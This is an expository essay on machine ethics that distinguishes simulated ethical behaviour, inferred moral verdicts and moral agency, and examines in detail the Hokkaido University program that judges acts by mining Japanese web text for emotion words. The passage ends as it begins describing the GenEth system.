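# Emotion-detecting AI, simulated ethical behaviour and moral agency

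## What simulation, inference and moral agency mean

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy. Its researchers try to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways, and they disagree about whether such a machine could ever be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for its actions. Some of this work relies on emotion detection, which assigns an emotion label, such as fear or joy, to a text, a voice or a face. The idea is that if people mostly write about an act with anger, they probably think it is wrong, and a program can extract that judgement from their writing.

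Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Machine Moral Development*, tested a program of this kind on Japanese web pages. For the phrase "stealing money", it found nine emotion words, three expressing anger and two sadness. It also checked the same pages against a second list, of words about the consequences of acts, and the matches concerned punishment and scolding. That version listed these associations but gave no verdict. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) used a rule that converts such a ranking into "good", "bad" or "ambiguous". For these nine words the rule would give "bad", since anger and sadness are both negative and together make up more than half.

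Almost anyone would agree with that answer. It is harder to say what the program has done in producing it.

### Behaving, inferring and judging

Someone who calls the program ethical might mean only that it simulates ethical behaviour, producing the conduct or verdicts that an ethical person would, whatever goes on inside it. Or they might mean that it infers an ethical judgement, working out from data or rules which verdict people would give or a principle would imply. Or they might mean that it is a moral agent, which judges the theft to be wrong and could act on that judgement. People easily confuse these claims, partly because all three are usually true of a decent human adult. But a program can simulate ethical behaviour without inferring an ethical judgement, and it can infer one without being a moral agent.

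Ethical behaviour can occur without ethical inference. A cash machine, for example, will not pay out more than the account holds, much as an honest bank clerk would not. It holds no information about what anyone thinks of theft and does no reasoning about right and wrong; its designers did that reasoning beforehand.

Systems that infer moral verdicts without being moral agents are just as common. A spreadsheet that tallies a survey and prints the majority's answer to "is tax evasion wrong?" has inferred a moral verdict from data, but nobody considers it a moral agent. A machine can also work out what a principle recommends without any record of what people think or feel. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a real robot that does this with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of its possible actions. The robot's designers call its ethics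 consequentialist, meaning that the results of an action decide whether it is right.

Moral agency also guarantees neither good conduct nor agreement with the majority. An embezzler may know what his neighbours would think of the fraud and commit it anyway, and we blame him because he is a moral agent. An early opponent of slavery in a slave-owning town was a moral agent too, but a test based on local opinion would have marked his verdicts as mistakes. A test that measures only agreement will therefore miss moral agency.

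Komuda and colleagues make part of this distinction in their own plans. They want to start with an "Artificial Moral Adviser", which would draw conclusions from web data and suggest that a user think again, without claiming to judge whether an act is good or wrong. They plan to follow it with an "Artificial Moral Agent", which would claim to make that judgment.

The word "simulate" can misleadingly suggest that something is fake. Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* describes artificial intelligence in general as the attempt to model or simulate human cognitive capacities, and some simulated capacities are real. A simulated adding machine really does add numbers, whereas a simulated storm produces no actual rain. Philosophers' disagreement about moral machines is largely about which of these examples ethics more closely resembles, and calling a system's behaviour simulated does not settle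 the question.

### Descriptive and normative ethics

The verdict "bad" is also ambiguous. It can belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what people consider right, or to normative ethics, the study of how acts ought to be judged. A historian who reports that most citizens of a city approved of slavery is doing descriptive ethics, and the report can be true even though slavery is wrong.

The program collects only descriptive data about stealing money, namely which words appear near that phrase and how often. If "bad" means "people regard this as bad", the program has made an inference about opinion, which one can check by asking people. The program would need a further premise to conclude from word counts that stealing money really is wrong.

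Komuda and colleagues offer two candidate premises. The first is that conscience approximates other people's opinions. They quote the seventeenth-century churchman Jeremy Taylor, for whom conscience is "in most men, an anticipation of the opinions of others". Taylor's remark describes how most consciences work, but it leaves open whether the opinions they anticipate are correct. The second, from Aristotle, is that pain is bad, so people should avoid acts that cause pain or negative emotions. This premise is normative, but it concerns the pain an act causes, whereas the program counts emotion words that occur near a mention of the act, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason. The researchers supplied both premises themselves rather than deriving them from the data.

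### Agents and patients

In ordinary usage, an agent is something that acts, not just something that has effects. A falling roof tile can injure a passer-by, but it is not an agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, reports a stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma. He defines an agent as anything that can have intentional mental states capable of producing actions, where "intentional" means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. On his account, a moral agent can also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma also argues that nothing could meet these conditions without consciousness.

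A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, describes the moral patient as the object of other people's ethical obligations. A newborn child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because we owe it care and cannot blame it for anything. Most adults are both. The debate about machines raises the stranger possibility of a being that is responsible for its actions but cannot be wronged.

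Writers on artificial moral agents rarely use the term in exactly Himma's sense. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, collect definitions that put the weight in different places:

- Competence. One survey counts as an artificial moral agent any software or robot "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior".
- Responsibility. A moral agent must be accountable for its actions and deserve praise or blame for them.
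- Autonomy. The behaviour must occur without direct, real-time input from a human user.

A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. On a generous reading, a cash machine meets the competence definition because it avoids at least one kind of immoral behaviour, but it fails on responsibility because nobody blames a cash machine. According to Reiter and colleagues, the philosopher John Sullins says that if robots are only tools, moral responsibility always lies with whoever uses them, and talk of artificial moral agents has no content.

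Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, distinguish moral accountability from moral responsibility. They call an agent accountable for something if the agent is its source and it can be morally evaluated. To be responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. On their definitions, a program could be accountable for a harmful recommendation without being responsible for it. Readers who find "accountable" too strong will probably prefer to say that the program caused the harm.

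### Moor's four levels

Most of the literature classifies machines using a scheme that James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, set out in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). His later essay for general readers, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives at least one example of each level.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. The consequences can also be bad, as with Moor's imagined date-comparing program, whose millennium bug causes harm only after the end of 1999.

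Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security features. Examples include cash machines and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. There are implicit unethical agents too, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. It can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Borrowing a distinction from moral philosophy, Moor says that explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics, while lesser machines act only *according to* it. His example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A self-driving car with the rule "avoid collisions" is an implicit agent, and one that avoids collisions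 because they may harm people comes closer to being an explicit one. Komuda and colleagues, who use this example, think the added reason favours form over content, since the simpler rule is enough for the car. That seems fair for collisions but is less convincing for cases that the designers did not foresee, where a system with only the rule has no underlying reason to guide it.

Full ethical agents are explicit ethical agents that also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human being.

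The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. A machine that only simulates having principles could therefore still count as explicit. The program that answers "bad" to stealing money is a borderline case. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider an agent explicit if normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning, and the rule that negative emotions count against an act looks like such a premise. But the program has no principles that could conflict, and no way to resolve a conflict. Its designers fairly describe their project as a first step towards an explicit moral agent.

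The step from explicit to full agent is the one that divides philosophers. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents and leave full agents to speculation. He doubts that a machine needs consciousness to do ethics. A chess program has none, yet it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well. He treats free will similarly. On one common view, people need moral freedom to overcome temptation, but engineers might build a robot without temptations.

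Moor's critics reply that the features he sets aside are what make something an agent. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that explicit and full agents coincide. Brey (2014) is more moderate, arguing that future robots may deliberate morally in ways that resemble human deliberation but will probably still lack important features of full-blown agents. Moor's scheme cannot settle this disagreement because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, he never defines what a moral agent is. They note that even whether an autopilot is an agent can be disputed.

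### Consciousness and sentience

"Consciousness", the most contested item on Moor's list, covers at least two things. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as feeling pain or seeing a red wall. A system has access consciousness of information if the information is available to its reasoning, memory and control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. A person with toothache has both kinds. The tooth hurts, and the person can report the pain, remember it the next day and ring the dentist. A machine might conceivably have something like access consciousness without the phenomenal kind if it registered damage to its arm, stored that fact and protected the arm from then on, but felt no pain.

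Sentience is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. It is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, at least in principle, since we can imagine a creature that consciously sees colours but neither enjoys nor minds anything. Many philosophers tie moral patienthood to sentience, arguing that others can wrong a being that can suffer. Whether moral agency also depends on sentience is a separate question.

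These distinctions matter for emotion detection because a program can label a sentence "anger" without feeling any. Moor accepts this and thinks that may be enough. A robot without emotions could learn about them by inference, rather than empathy, from a database of human needs and the behaviour that signals them. But the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey argues, in work that Reiter and colleagues summarise, that machines do not care about human lives and only decide as if they did, so words like "ethical" and "moral" do not meaningfully apply to their decisions. A blunter objection, which appears in the abstract of Moor's 2006 paper, is that ethics is simply the expression of emotion and machines cannot have emotions, so machine ethics does not exist. Both premises are open to challenge, since many philosophers deny that moral judgements merely express feelings, and the claim that no machine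 could have an emotion depends on a theory of what emotions are.

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without a human directing it moment by moment, as when a car finds its own way through traffic. In ethics, autonomy means self-government. Kant, as Czyszczoń summarises him, took a moral agent to be someone who can legislate for themselves. Moral autonomy in this sense means governing oneself by values one can examine, endorse or reject.

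A system can act without human direction and still be unable to make moral judgements of its own. The emotion-searching program runs from query to verdict with no human input, so an engineer could fairly call it autonomous, but it cannot look at what people on the web feel about theft and conclude that they are wrong. By contrast, others direct almost everything a soldier under close command does, but he can still recognise an order as criminal and refuse it.

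Authors often do not state which sense they intend. Tolmeijer and colleagues dropped the phrase "autonomous moral agent" from their survey because "autonomous" had various meanings across the systems they reviewed and "agent" was open to debate. They use "ethical machine" instead.

Philosophers have given three main answers to the question of whether a machine could be a moral agent. Some hold that moral conduct does not require a mind, so a machine can be a moral agent if it interacts, adapts and acts in the right ways. Others hold that a system that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. A third group takes an intermediate view, holding that a moral agent must understand and respond to moral reasons but need not feel anything.

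## How a program judges acts by searching for emotions

A language-processing laboratory at Hokkaido University in Sapporo developed the program that searched Japanese web pages for feelings about stealing money. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki published the first outline of the idea in 2005. Michal Ptaszynski and Wenhan Shi contributed to it over the next few years, as did Radoslaw Komuda, who worked in a theology faculty in Poland. The program's central component is an emotion detector that the group first built to help computers hold conversations.

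### From an average personality to a moral reasoning agent

Rzepka and Araki first tried to give a talking program a personality by averaging the habits of Japanese internet users. If most users wore jeans and liked beer, "Mr. Internet" did too. This was much harder than they expected, so they looked for other uses for their statistics. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed one for household robots. A robot will sometimes have to act while its owner is out, perhaps with small children or an intruder in the flat. It could search the web for what people usually do in such a situation and how they feel about the results. They called this search a "safety valve".

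The proposal used two measures. The first, Positiveness, compares how often people write that they like or dislike something, with extra weight for the stronger words:

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

Each word in the formula stands for the number of times people use it about the thing in question. As printed, the formula gives a high value to things people dislike. The fraction is presumably upside down, because Rzepka and Araki treat high Positiveness as good everywhere else. The measure can pick up small differences in wording. For example, most Japanese writers like beer, but opinions of "warm beer" are mainly negative.

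The second measure, Usualness, depends on how often a combination of words occurs, and a combination that nobody has written counts as abnormal. It relies on the assumption that the majority is always correct. Rzepka and Araki admitted that this might not be perfect but expected common mistakes to be harmless, like not knowing the latest satellite measurement of Mount Everest. But a common mistake about how to treat servants or foreigners can hurt many people, unlike a mistake about a mountain's height.

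They argued mainly by analogy with language. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most behave decently without studying ethics, so a robot might also learn decent behaviour from examples. They suggested that a machine "imitating millions not few" could be safer than one that obeys general rules chosen by a handful of people.

The emotion detector came next. In *Towards Context Aware Emotional Intelligence in Machines*, Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues (2009) wanted a conversational program to notice whether a user's emotion suited the situation, which takes more than recognising the emotion. A system that reads faces will wrongly label a crying person "sad" if the person is chopping an onion. Anger can be a fair response to an insult or an unfair way to treat one's children.

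They combined two programs. The first, ML-Ask, looks for signs of emotion in what the user types, such as exclamations and vulgar words, and then for words that name a particular emotion. ML-Ask separated emotional sentences from neutral ones about as well as the better human judges, but scored only 62.5% of the human average at naming the emotion. The second program, which Shi had designed, searches the web for the situation the user describes and lists the emotions other people express about it. For "Oh no, the PC has broken", the list began with fear (28 of 133 matches), sadness (26) and dislike (16).

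If the user's emotion is on the list, the combined system treats it as appropriate. For example, it congratulates a user who is happy about passing an exam, because the web search also returns joy. When a user would be happy if somebody died of cancer, the search returns fear and sadness, so the system replies, "Are you sure that is what you are really feeling?"

To test the system, 13 students each talked with two chat programs, one of which made puns. Twenty of the 26 conversations contained an emotion specific enough to check, and ten other students judged each of those 20. Ptaszynski and colleagues counted the system as right if at least four of the ten judges agreed with it. It was right about whether the emotion was appropriate in 45% of conversations when the specific emotion had to fit, and in 50% when only its general type did. If one agreeing judge was enough, the figures rose to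 85% and 80%, but with ten judges somebody will often agree by chance. Ptaszynski, Rzepka and Araki (2009) reported in *A Pragmatic Approach to Implementation of Emotional Intelligence in Machines* that a later version reached 60–70% by searching only blogs and handling words that change the force of an emotional expression.

That paper also makes clear that the group wanted a machine that registers what the user feels, not one with emotions of its own. An agent with a built-in "fear" routine that starts whenever a task fails might become paranoid or depressive after enough failures, which would make it useless.

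In this method, an "appropriate" emotion is a common one. Ptaszynski and colleagues give "I'm so depressed for the Easter is coming" as an example of an inappropriate emotion, but a person whose mother died at Easter would have good reason to feel it. The method also classes delight at a man's being hit by a car as inappropriate, which most people would consider a moral judgement as well as a statistical one. That made it easy to extend the method to ethics. If the program ignores the user's own emotion and keeps only the list of what other people feel about an act, the list begins to look like a public verdict on it.

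Rzepka, Masui and Araki took that step in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (2009), using inputs that consisted of an actor, an object and an action. They had in mind a toy robot that would listen to children talk and give them advice. They compared their method to the way children learn to behave well long before they can read Aristotle or Kant, and said they wanted to simulate common ethical behaviour "without analyzing why the majority react correctly". A year later Komuda and colleagues added to Shi's program a second word list, which covered the social consequences of acts, and called the result a "moral reasoning agent".

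### How the search works

The steps changed little over the years, though the search engine and the word lists did.

1. The program parses the input phrase. A standard tool for Japanese splits it into words and labels the parts of speech.
2. It adds endings to the verb that express cause or condition. The five usual ones are *-te*, *-to*, *-node*, *-kara* and *-tara*, which do roughly the work of "and so", "if", "when" and "because".
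3. It sends each new phrase to a search engine as an exact query and collects short extracts from the results. The 2013 version collected up to 500 extracts per query, or 2,500 in all.
4. It looks in the extracts for words from the emotion list and from the list of social consequences.
5. It adds up the matches in each category and ranks the categories.
6. It converts the ranking into a verdict. The 2010 version stopped before this step.

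The second step matters most for what the result means. Someone who writes "because he stole money", rather than just "stole money", will probably go on to describe a consequence. Shi and his colleagues relied on a linguist's finding that Japanese speakers tend to express emotion after endings of this kind. They compared eleven such endings on the web and kept five, which accounted for about 93% of the emotional matches.

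The emotion words come from a dictionary that Akira Nakamura compiled from Japanese literature. He sorted them into ten categories: joy, anger, sadness, fear, shame, fondness, dislike, excitement, relief and surprise. The entries include adjectives such as *ureshii* (happy) and idioms such as "one's heart is dancing". The 2010 version of the list had 2,100 entries, a quarter of them for dislike. More than half belonged to the five clearly negative categories, so the program could match more negative expressions than positive ones.

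For the social consequences, the researchers drew on Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops. In his theory, children first judge an act by the punishment it brings, then by what they can gain from it. Later they care about social approval, then about law and order, and some people finally reason from a social contract or universal principles. The group turned the earlier stages into five pairs of word categories. *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) describes how the group filled these categories, mostly with words from Japanese thesauruses.

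| Positive consequences (entries) | Negative consequences (entries) |
|---|---|
| Praise (18) | Reprimands (33) |
| Awards (25) | Penalties (15) |
| Society's approval (8) | Society's disapproval (8) |
| Legal (8) | Illegal (8) |
| Forgivable (6) | Unforgivable (5) |

The two lists can conflict. In the 2010 results, joy was the most common emotion for "eating beef", with 14 of 48 matches, while the consequence words pointed to punishment.

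### From a ranking to a verdict

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) supplied the missing rule. The program takes the three highest-ranking categories and applies these conditions:

- If the first category has more than 50% of the matches, only that category counts.
- If it does not, but the first two together have more than 50%, both of them count.
- If two-thirds of the results are positive, the verdict is "good". If two-thirds are negative, it is "bad".
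- If there is no such majority, the verdict is "ambiguous".
- If the search finds fewer than three matches, it has failed and there is no verdict.

The 2010 paper gives counts but no verdicts. Applying the rule to these earlier counts shows how it works. In an easy case, the phrase "son marrying someone", the program found 99 emotion words, of which 88 expressed joy and eight fondness. Joy has 89% of the matches, so no other emotion counts and the verdict is "good".

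The verdict on "Someone has killed a man" depends on which version of the rule the program uses. The program found 97 emotion words, including 32 for fear, 16 for excitement and 15 for sadness. Fear and excitement together make up 49.5% of the matches, just short of half, and the rule does not specify what happens then. If all three categories count, exactly two-thirds are negative, because Ptaszynski and colleagues class fear and sadness as negative and excitement as positive. That is enough for "bad" under the written rule, but the flowchart in the same 2013 paper requires *more* than two-thirds, which makes killing a man "ambiguous".

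Further evidence of fear could make the verdict milder. With two more fear words, fear and excitement would have 50 of 99 matches, just over half. Sadness would no longer count, leaving one negative category and one positive one, and the verdict would be "ambiguous" on either version. No human judge would become less sure that a killing was wrong on learning that it had frightened two more people. The rule goes wrong because it counts categories without regard to their size and treats excitement about a killing as a point in the killing's favour.

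### How well the verdicts matched people's

The researchers tested their programs by comparing the programs' verdicts with human ratings. For the 2013 test they took 69 phrases from a brainstorming session over ethics textbooks, ranging from "killing a child" and "causing a war" to "eating a hamburger". Nine Japanese people aged 22 to 29, seven of them men, rated each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical), or marked it as dependent on context. An average below −2.5 counted as bad, one above +2.5 as good, and anything in between as ambiguous.

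The researchers report most results as F-scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the program's answers that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the cases it should have got right that it did get right, so it falls whenever the program fails to answer. The F-score is 2PR / (P + R). It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high score by answering only the easy questions. For a related test on 127 phrases, Rzepka and Araki's *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* reports precision of 78.2% for emotional consequences but an F-score of only 0.52, which implies recall of about 39%.

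The 2013 test compared two versions of the program. One used the Yahoo Japan search engine, and the other used 274 million sentences from a Japanese blogging service, which the researchers could search on their own machine. The blog version scored 0.520 and the Yahoo version 0.502, a gap that one or two verdicts could account for in a set of 69 phrases. The result is interesting mainly because a modest collection of blogs could do about as well as a commercial search engine.

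When the researchers kept the causal endings, the program found consequences in the blogs for only six phrases. They therefore dropped the endings and cut each verb to its stem, so that a search would match many more sentences. But the endings were the best reason to think that an emotion word near the phrase described a *result* of the act. Without them, a match shows only that words for the act and the emotion appeared close together.

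The word list made a larger difference than the source of the text. In the 2012 report, which used 72 phrases and seven raters, Rzepka and Araki found that the full emotion list, then 1,677 entries, gave correct verdicts in 40.7% of cases. Many of the entries were archaic expressions from literature. After they cut the list to the 145 most frequent entries, accuracy rose to 77%. The consequence list reached 70.3% and often supplied a verdict where the emotion list had found nothing. Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, later reported 77.8% agreement between computer and humans. These figures seem to leave out the phrases for which the program found too little to judge, so they probably overstate how often a user would get a correct answer.

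Komuda and colleagues deliberately accepted low recall. They argue that it is more natural for a program listening to people's conversation to miss an immoral remark than to misjudge an innocent one.

In *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, Rzepka and Araki (2015) next tried to reduce what they called explicit errors, where the program answers "good" and people answer "bad", or the reverse. They had the program analyse the text more closely, bringing back the causal and conditional endings and raising their number to fifteen. The program now counted a word only if it came after the act, so "he was unhappy for a long time, but after he married a nice girl his life changed" no longer counted against marriage. It ignored matches with a negation in the relevant part of the sentence and discarded duplicates. They also replaced the ranking of categories with a simpler count of positive and negative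 matches.

On 68 phrases rated by seven people, the F-score fell slightly, from 0.467 for the older system to 0.445 for the newer one. Explicit errors fell from six to two, neither of which the older system had made. This is probably an improvement overall for a system that gives moral advice, since calling a wicked act good is worse than calling it ambiguous. But the numbers are tiny, and a program can also avoid explicit errors by giving fewer definite verdicts. When Rzepka and Araki widened the band of results that counted as ambiguous, explicit errors fell for that reason alone.

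All these tests measure agreement with a few young Japanese people, most of them men. The raters interpreted the phrases differently. For "driving a car", some thought of getting to work and others of accidents. One rater might have no objection to pork but mark "eating a pig" as ambiguous because other people consider it unethical. The programs therefore had no agreed answer to match for many ordinary acts.

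### Two verdicts that went wrong

The first of the two new errors concerned "preventing conception", which the program judged the opposite way from the raters. When Rzepka and Araki looked at the sentences behind this verdict, they found that most of the bloggers were writing about their pets and how the animals had reacted. The raters had presumably been thinking of people, but the program's matching did not distinguish people from pets.

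The program's second error was to judge "preventing a war" as bad. The search had found few sentences, and the result depended on one of them. Its author wrote that to prevent wars it is not enough to tell our children that "war is a misery" and "war is a tragedy". The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" against preventing war because they are negative words, came after the phrase and were not negated. The search also went wrong because *tame*, one of the Japanese endings, can express a purpose as well as a cause, and this sentence was about what one must do *in order to* prevent wars, not the results of preventing them.

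Anyone who understood that sentence would take it as support for preventing war, since its author evidently thinks war is terrible. The program found the right words but attached them to preventing war rather than to war itself. Rzepka and Araki proposed leaving out sentences with quotations for now and looking more closely at each ending. Those changes would fix the error with this sentence, but writers have many other ways to mention misery without blaming it on the act being judged.

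Earlier results contain similar accidents. The 2010 search for "killing 3 people" found only five emotion words, one of which expressed joy. Komuda and colleagues suggest that this word may have come from a review of a computer game, where shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. For "killing a president", the 2015 program retrieved sentences but found none of its keywords in them, so it had no basis for judging an act that almost everyone would find easy to judge.

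### The researchers' case for the crowd

The group defends the method by citing Jeremy Taylor's remark that conscience mostly anticipates other people's opinions, and a psychological finding by Ross Thompson and colleagues that children acquire a conscience by learning emotional patterns from the people around them. They conclude that we can treat conscience as an approximation of others' opinions. The web is a huge collection of such opinions and of people's experiences, so a program that mines it for emotions should be able to estimate how a person's conscience would judge an act.

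The argument is weakest where it moves from how conscience develops to what conscience is. Children do learn from other people's anger and pleasure, but mostly from a few people who know them and respond to what they have just done, which is a different kind of source from an average over strangers. People can also reject what they learned. Someone who grew up among cheerful racists may come to feel ashamed of their jokes, and it would be odd to call that person's conscience a poor estimate of local opinion.

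The second part of the defence is the "wisdom of crowds", a phrase the group took from the journalist James Surowiecki. Under the right conditions, the combined judgement of many people is better than that of most individuals because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, as when people guess the number of sweets in a jar. In their 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki acknowledge that crowds can do worse than individuals when members influence one another or follow a charismatic leader, and that the opinions of Japanese bloggers may not represent Japanese society. Moral prejudice is a particularly hard case because people pick it up from one another and err in the same direction.

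The researchers have further reasons for trusting the crowd. *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup* (Rzepka, Komuda and Araki, 2009) assumes that most people follow the Golden Rule and treat others as they would like to be treated. The 2014 paper adds that most people judge others correctly, even if they are wrong about why. This fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements come from quick, unconscious feelings, which people explain afterwards. If he is right, a program that collects feelings may lose little by ignoring the explanations. Using the crowd is also practical, because people have probably blogged about most of the situations a robot might meet, which are too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

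The tests support only the claim that emotion words in Japanese blogs often predict how young Japanese people will rate a short description of an act. They cannot show that the crowd is right, because they used the majority view of a small group as the correct answer, and a program that reproduced a shared prejudice would have scored well.

The researchers know about this gap and have planned a mechanism for doubting common sense. Under the 2014 plan, the program would compare what it had learned from the crowd with reliable sources, such as frequently cited scientific papers, mainly to protect it against conspiracy theories and other mass delusions. The 2015 plan adds legal documents and blogs in other languages. A separate project would try to detect people's common statistical mistakes, using Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on biases in judgement. The extension to other languages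 did begin, and *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (Rzepka, Li and Araki, 2018) describes preliminary tests in English and Chinese.

Such checks would help most with mistakes of fact. If people condemn a vaccine because they believe it causes a disease, medical papers can show that the belief is false. It is less clear what the program should do when people agree on the facts but make different moral judgments. Rzepka and Araki mention Osama bin Laden, whom some groups regarded as a hero and others wanted dead. A search in several languages would reveal that disagreement but not resolve it. Legal documents are also an uncertain guide, because a town that approved of slavery would usually have had laws that permitted it.

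### From adviser to agent

Komuda and colleagues plan to start with an Artificial Moral Adviser, which would have to justify its suggestions but would leave the verdict to the user. They compare it to the part of conscience that works before an act. People also feel content or remorseful afterwards, so the next step is a program that searches for the emotions of those who took part and marks the act as a success or a failure. The last step is an Artificial Moral Agent, which would judge acts on its own authority.

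In the 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki distinguish advisers from agents differently. They think that an ethical decision maker needs a self but an adviser does not. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without a self, and a toy that warns parents about a child's worrying remarks could also work without one. A robot that acts in someone's home has to know what it is and what it can do. If somebody tells a robot vacuum cleaner "Baby is sleeping!", it must work out that it is making the noise and should stop.

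Rzepka and Araki would build this modest self from statements in ordinary language, such as "you are a robot vacuum cleaner", and descriptions of what the commands do. They want to fix these in advance because users might lie. If a child persuaded the robot that it was a tank, it might refuse to clean. If someone taught it to call dust "people", it might conclude that it was killing people and should not operate. So the self that separates their decision maker from their adviser is a reliable description of the machine's type and functions. It does not include the ability to ask whether the majority's values are worth having. Whether a system that borrows its values could govern itself is a separate problem.

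Rzepka later turned to building collections of examples for machine learning. *Development of a System for Collecting Context Data* (Rzepka, 2022) describes this work.

### What the program represents

For each act, the program has only the phrase itself, the extracts that contain it, and the number of matches in each category. Some facts that matter to moral judgement affect those numbers, but the program does not represent them separately.

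Komuda and colleagues wanted to see each event from the perspective of the doer, the person affected and a spectator, and they searched for "to fire somebody" and "to be fired" as separate phrases. The first search most often returned fear (7 of 40 matches), followed by joy and excitement (6 each). The second most often returned sadness (6 of 25), followed by fear (5) and joy (4). This difference makes sense, since losing a job is usually sadder than ending someone else's. But the two searches are unrelated, and the program has no record that every firing involves both people or that one of them causes the other's sadness.

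The program also doesn't record whose emotion a word describes, so it counts every joyful word the same. For "deceiving a friend", the 2010 search found 14 emotion words, including six for joy and three for fear. Under the 2013 rule both categories count, and the verdict is "ambiguous". The joy might belong to a liar who got away with it or to a friend who enjoyed a surprise party. Most people would judge those two acts very differently and would not let the liar's pleasure excuse the lie.

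A planned successor, CAMILLA, would handle some of this better. It would turn "John killed Jim" into "a human killed a human", check that such an event is possible, and then search for sentences that fit the pattern. The pattern would have separate places for the killer and the victim, but it would omit everything particular about John and Jim. Rzepka and Araki pointed out in 2015 that categories such as human, animal and object are too coarse, since people care more about their mothers than about strangers.

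Intentions are harder to find than victims, because writers often leave them out. The 2010 paper lists the actor's motives and intentions among the things a moral reasoner should consider, and it proposes a more specific search to handle phrases like "in self-defence" or "by accident". Rzepka and Araki later added a list of words for fourteen human instincts, taken from the psychologist William McDougall. The program looked for these words before the description of an act, where a writer might mention its cause, and looked for consequences after it. When Rzepka checked the top instinct for each act, 75% of the program's choices seemed right to him. Its mistakes show that the words are only loosely connected to intentions. For example, it attributed cheating on a partner to the parental instinct, whose word list includes terms for love, kindness and attachment. Those words may well occur in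 stories about affairs without showing what the cheating partner intended.

The same project tried to measure how much pleasure or pain an act causes, using the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus". Bentham proposed assessing an act by factors such as the intensity and duration of the feelings it produces and the number of people it affects. The program adds half a point to a match that follows a word like "very" and subtracts half a point after "a bit". It can also convert "from morning till evening" into 0.4582 days. These refinements help it estimate how strongly people express a feeling and how long something lasts, but not whether the person in pain deserved better or had agreed to the risk.

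The program's greatest omission is that it gives no reasons for its verdicts. Komuda and colleagues themselves observe that the justification is what matters in a moral judgement, and they cite Kohlberg's best-known test case, in which a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg was interested in how people explained their answers, because two people who agree that Heinz should steal the drug may have quite different reasons. The program can show a user which words it found, such as bloggers' expressions of anger, and the sentences containing them. That explains how it arrived at "bad", but not what is wrong with theft.

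The program's list of consequences leaves it close to the bottom of Kohlberg's scale, where children judge an act by the punishment that follows. Komuda and colleagues illustrate that stage with a child whose parents ground him for a day for killing his hamster, but for a week for spoiling his dinner with sweets. The child concludes that eating the sweets was worse. A program that counts words for scolding and punishment could make the same mistake, because it has no information about why the parents were angry or whether their anger was fair.

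## What other ethical-reasoning systems compute

The Hokkaido program takes its values from feelings that strangers express online. Other researchers have started from ethicists' verdicts, the past decisions of a professional body, estimates of battlefield damage, or judgements they paid thousands of people to make. Their systems compute answers in different ways, but the starting material matters at least as much as the method because it determines what the answers are evidence of.

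### GenEth: a principle from settled cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think that machines should act on principles that ethicists agree on. Ethicists often agree about particular cases even though they continue to disagree about theories, so *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that collects agreed cases and looks for a principle that fits them all.

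The approach draws heavily on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several basic duties and that any of them can give way to another. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that, on his view, a theory with only one principle is bound to fail. Two related programs, MedEthEx and EthEl, had already used the same learning technique. MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminded patients to take their medicine.

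GenEth compares two possible actions. An ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature gets a whole number, positive if the action has it and negative if the action lacks it. From these scores, and no other details of the case, the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

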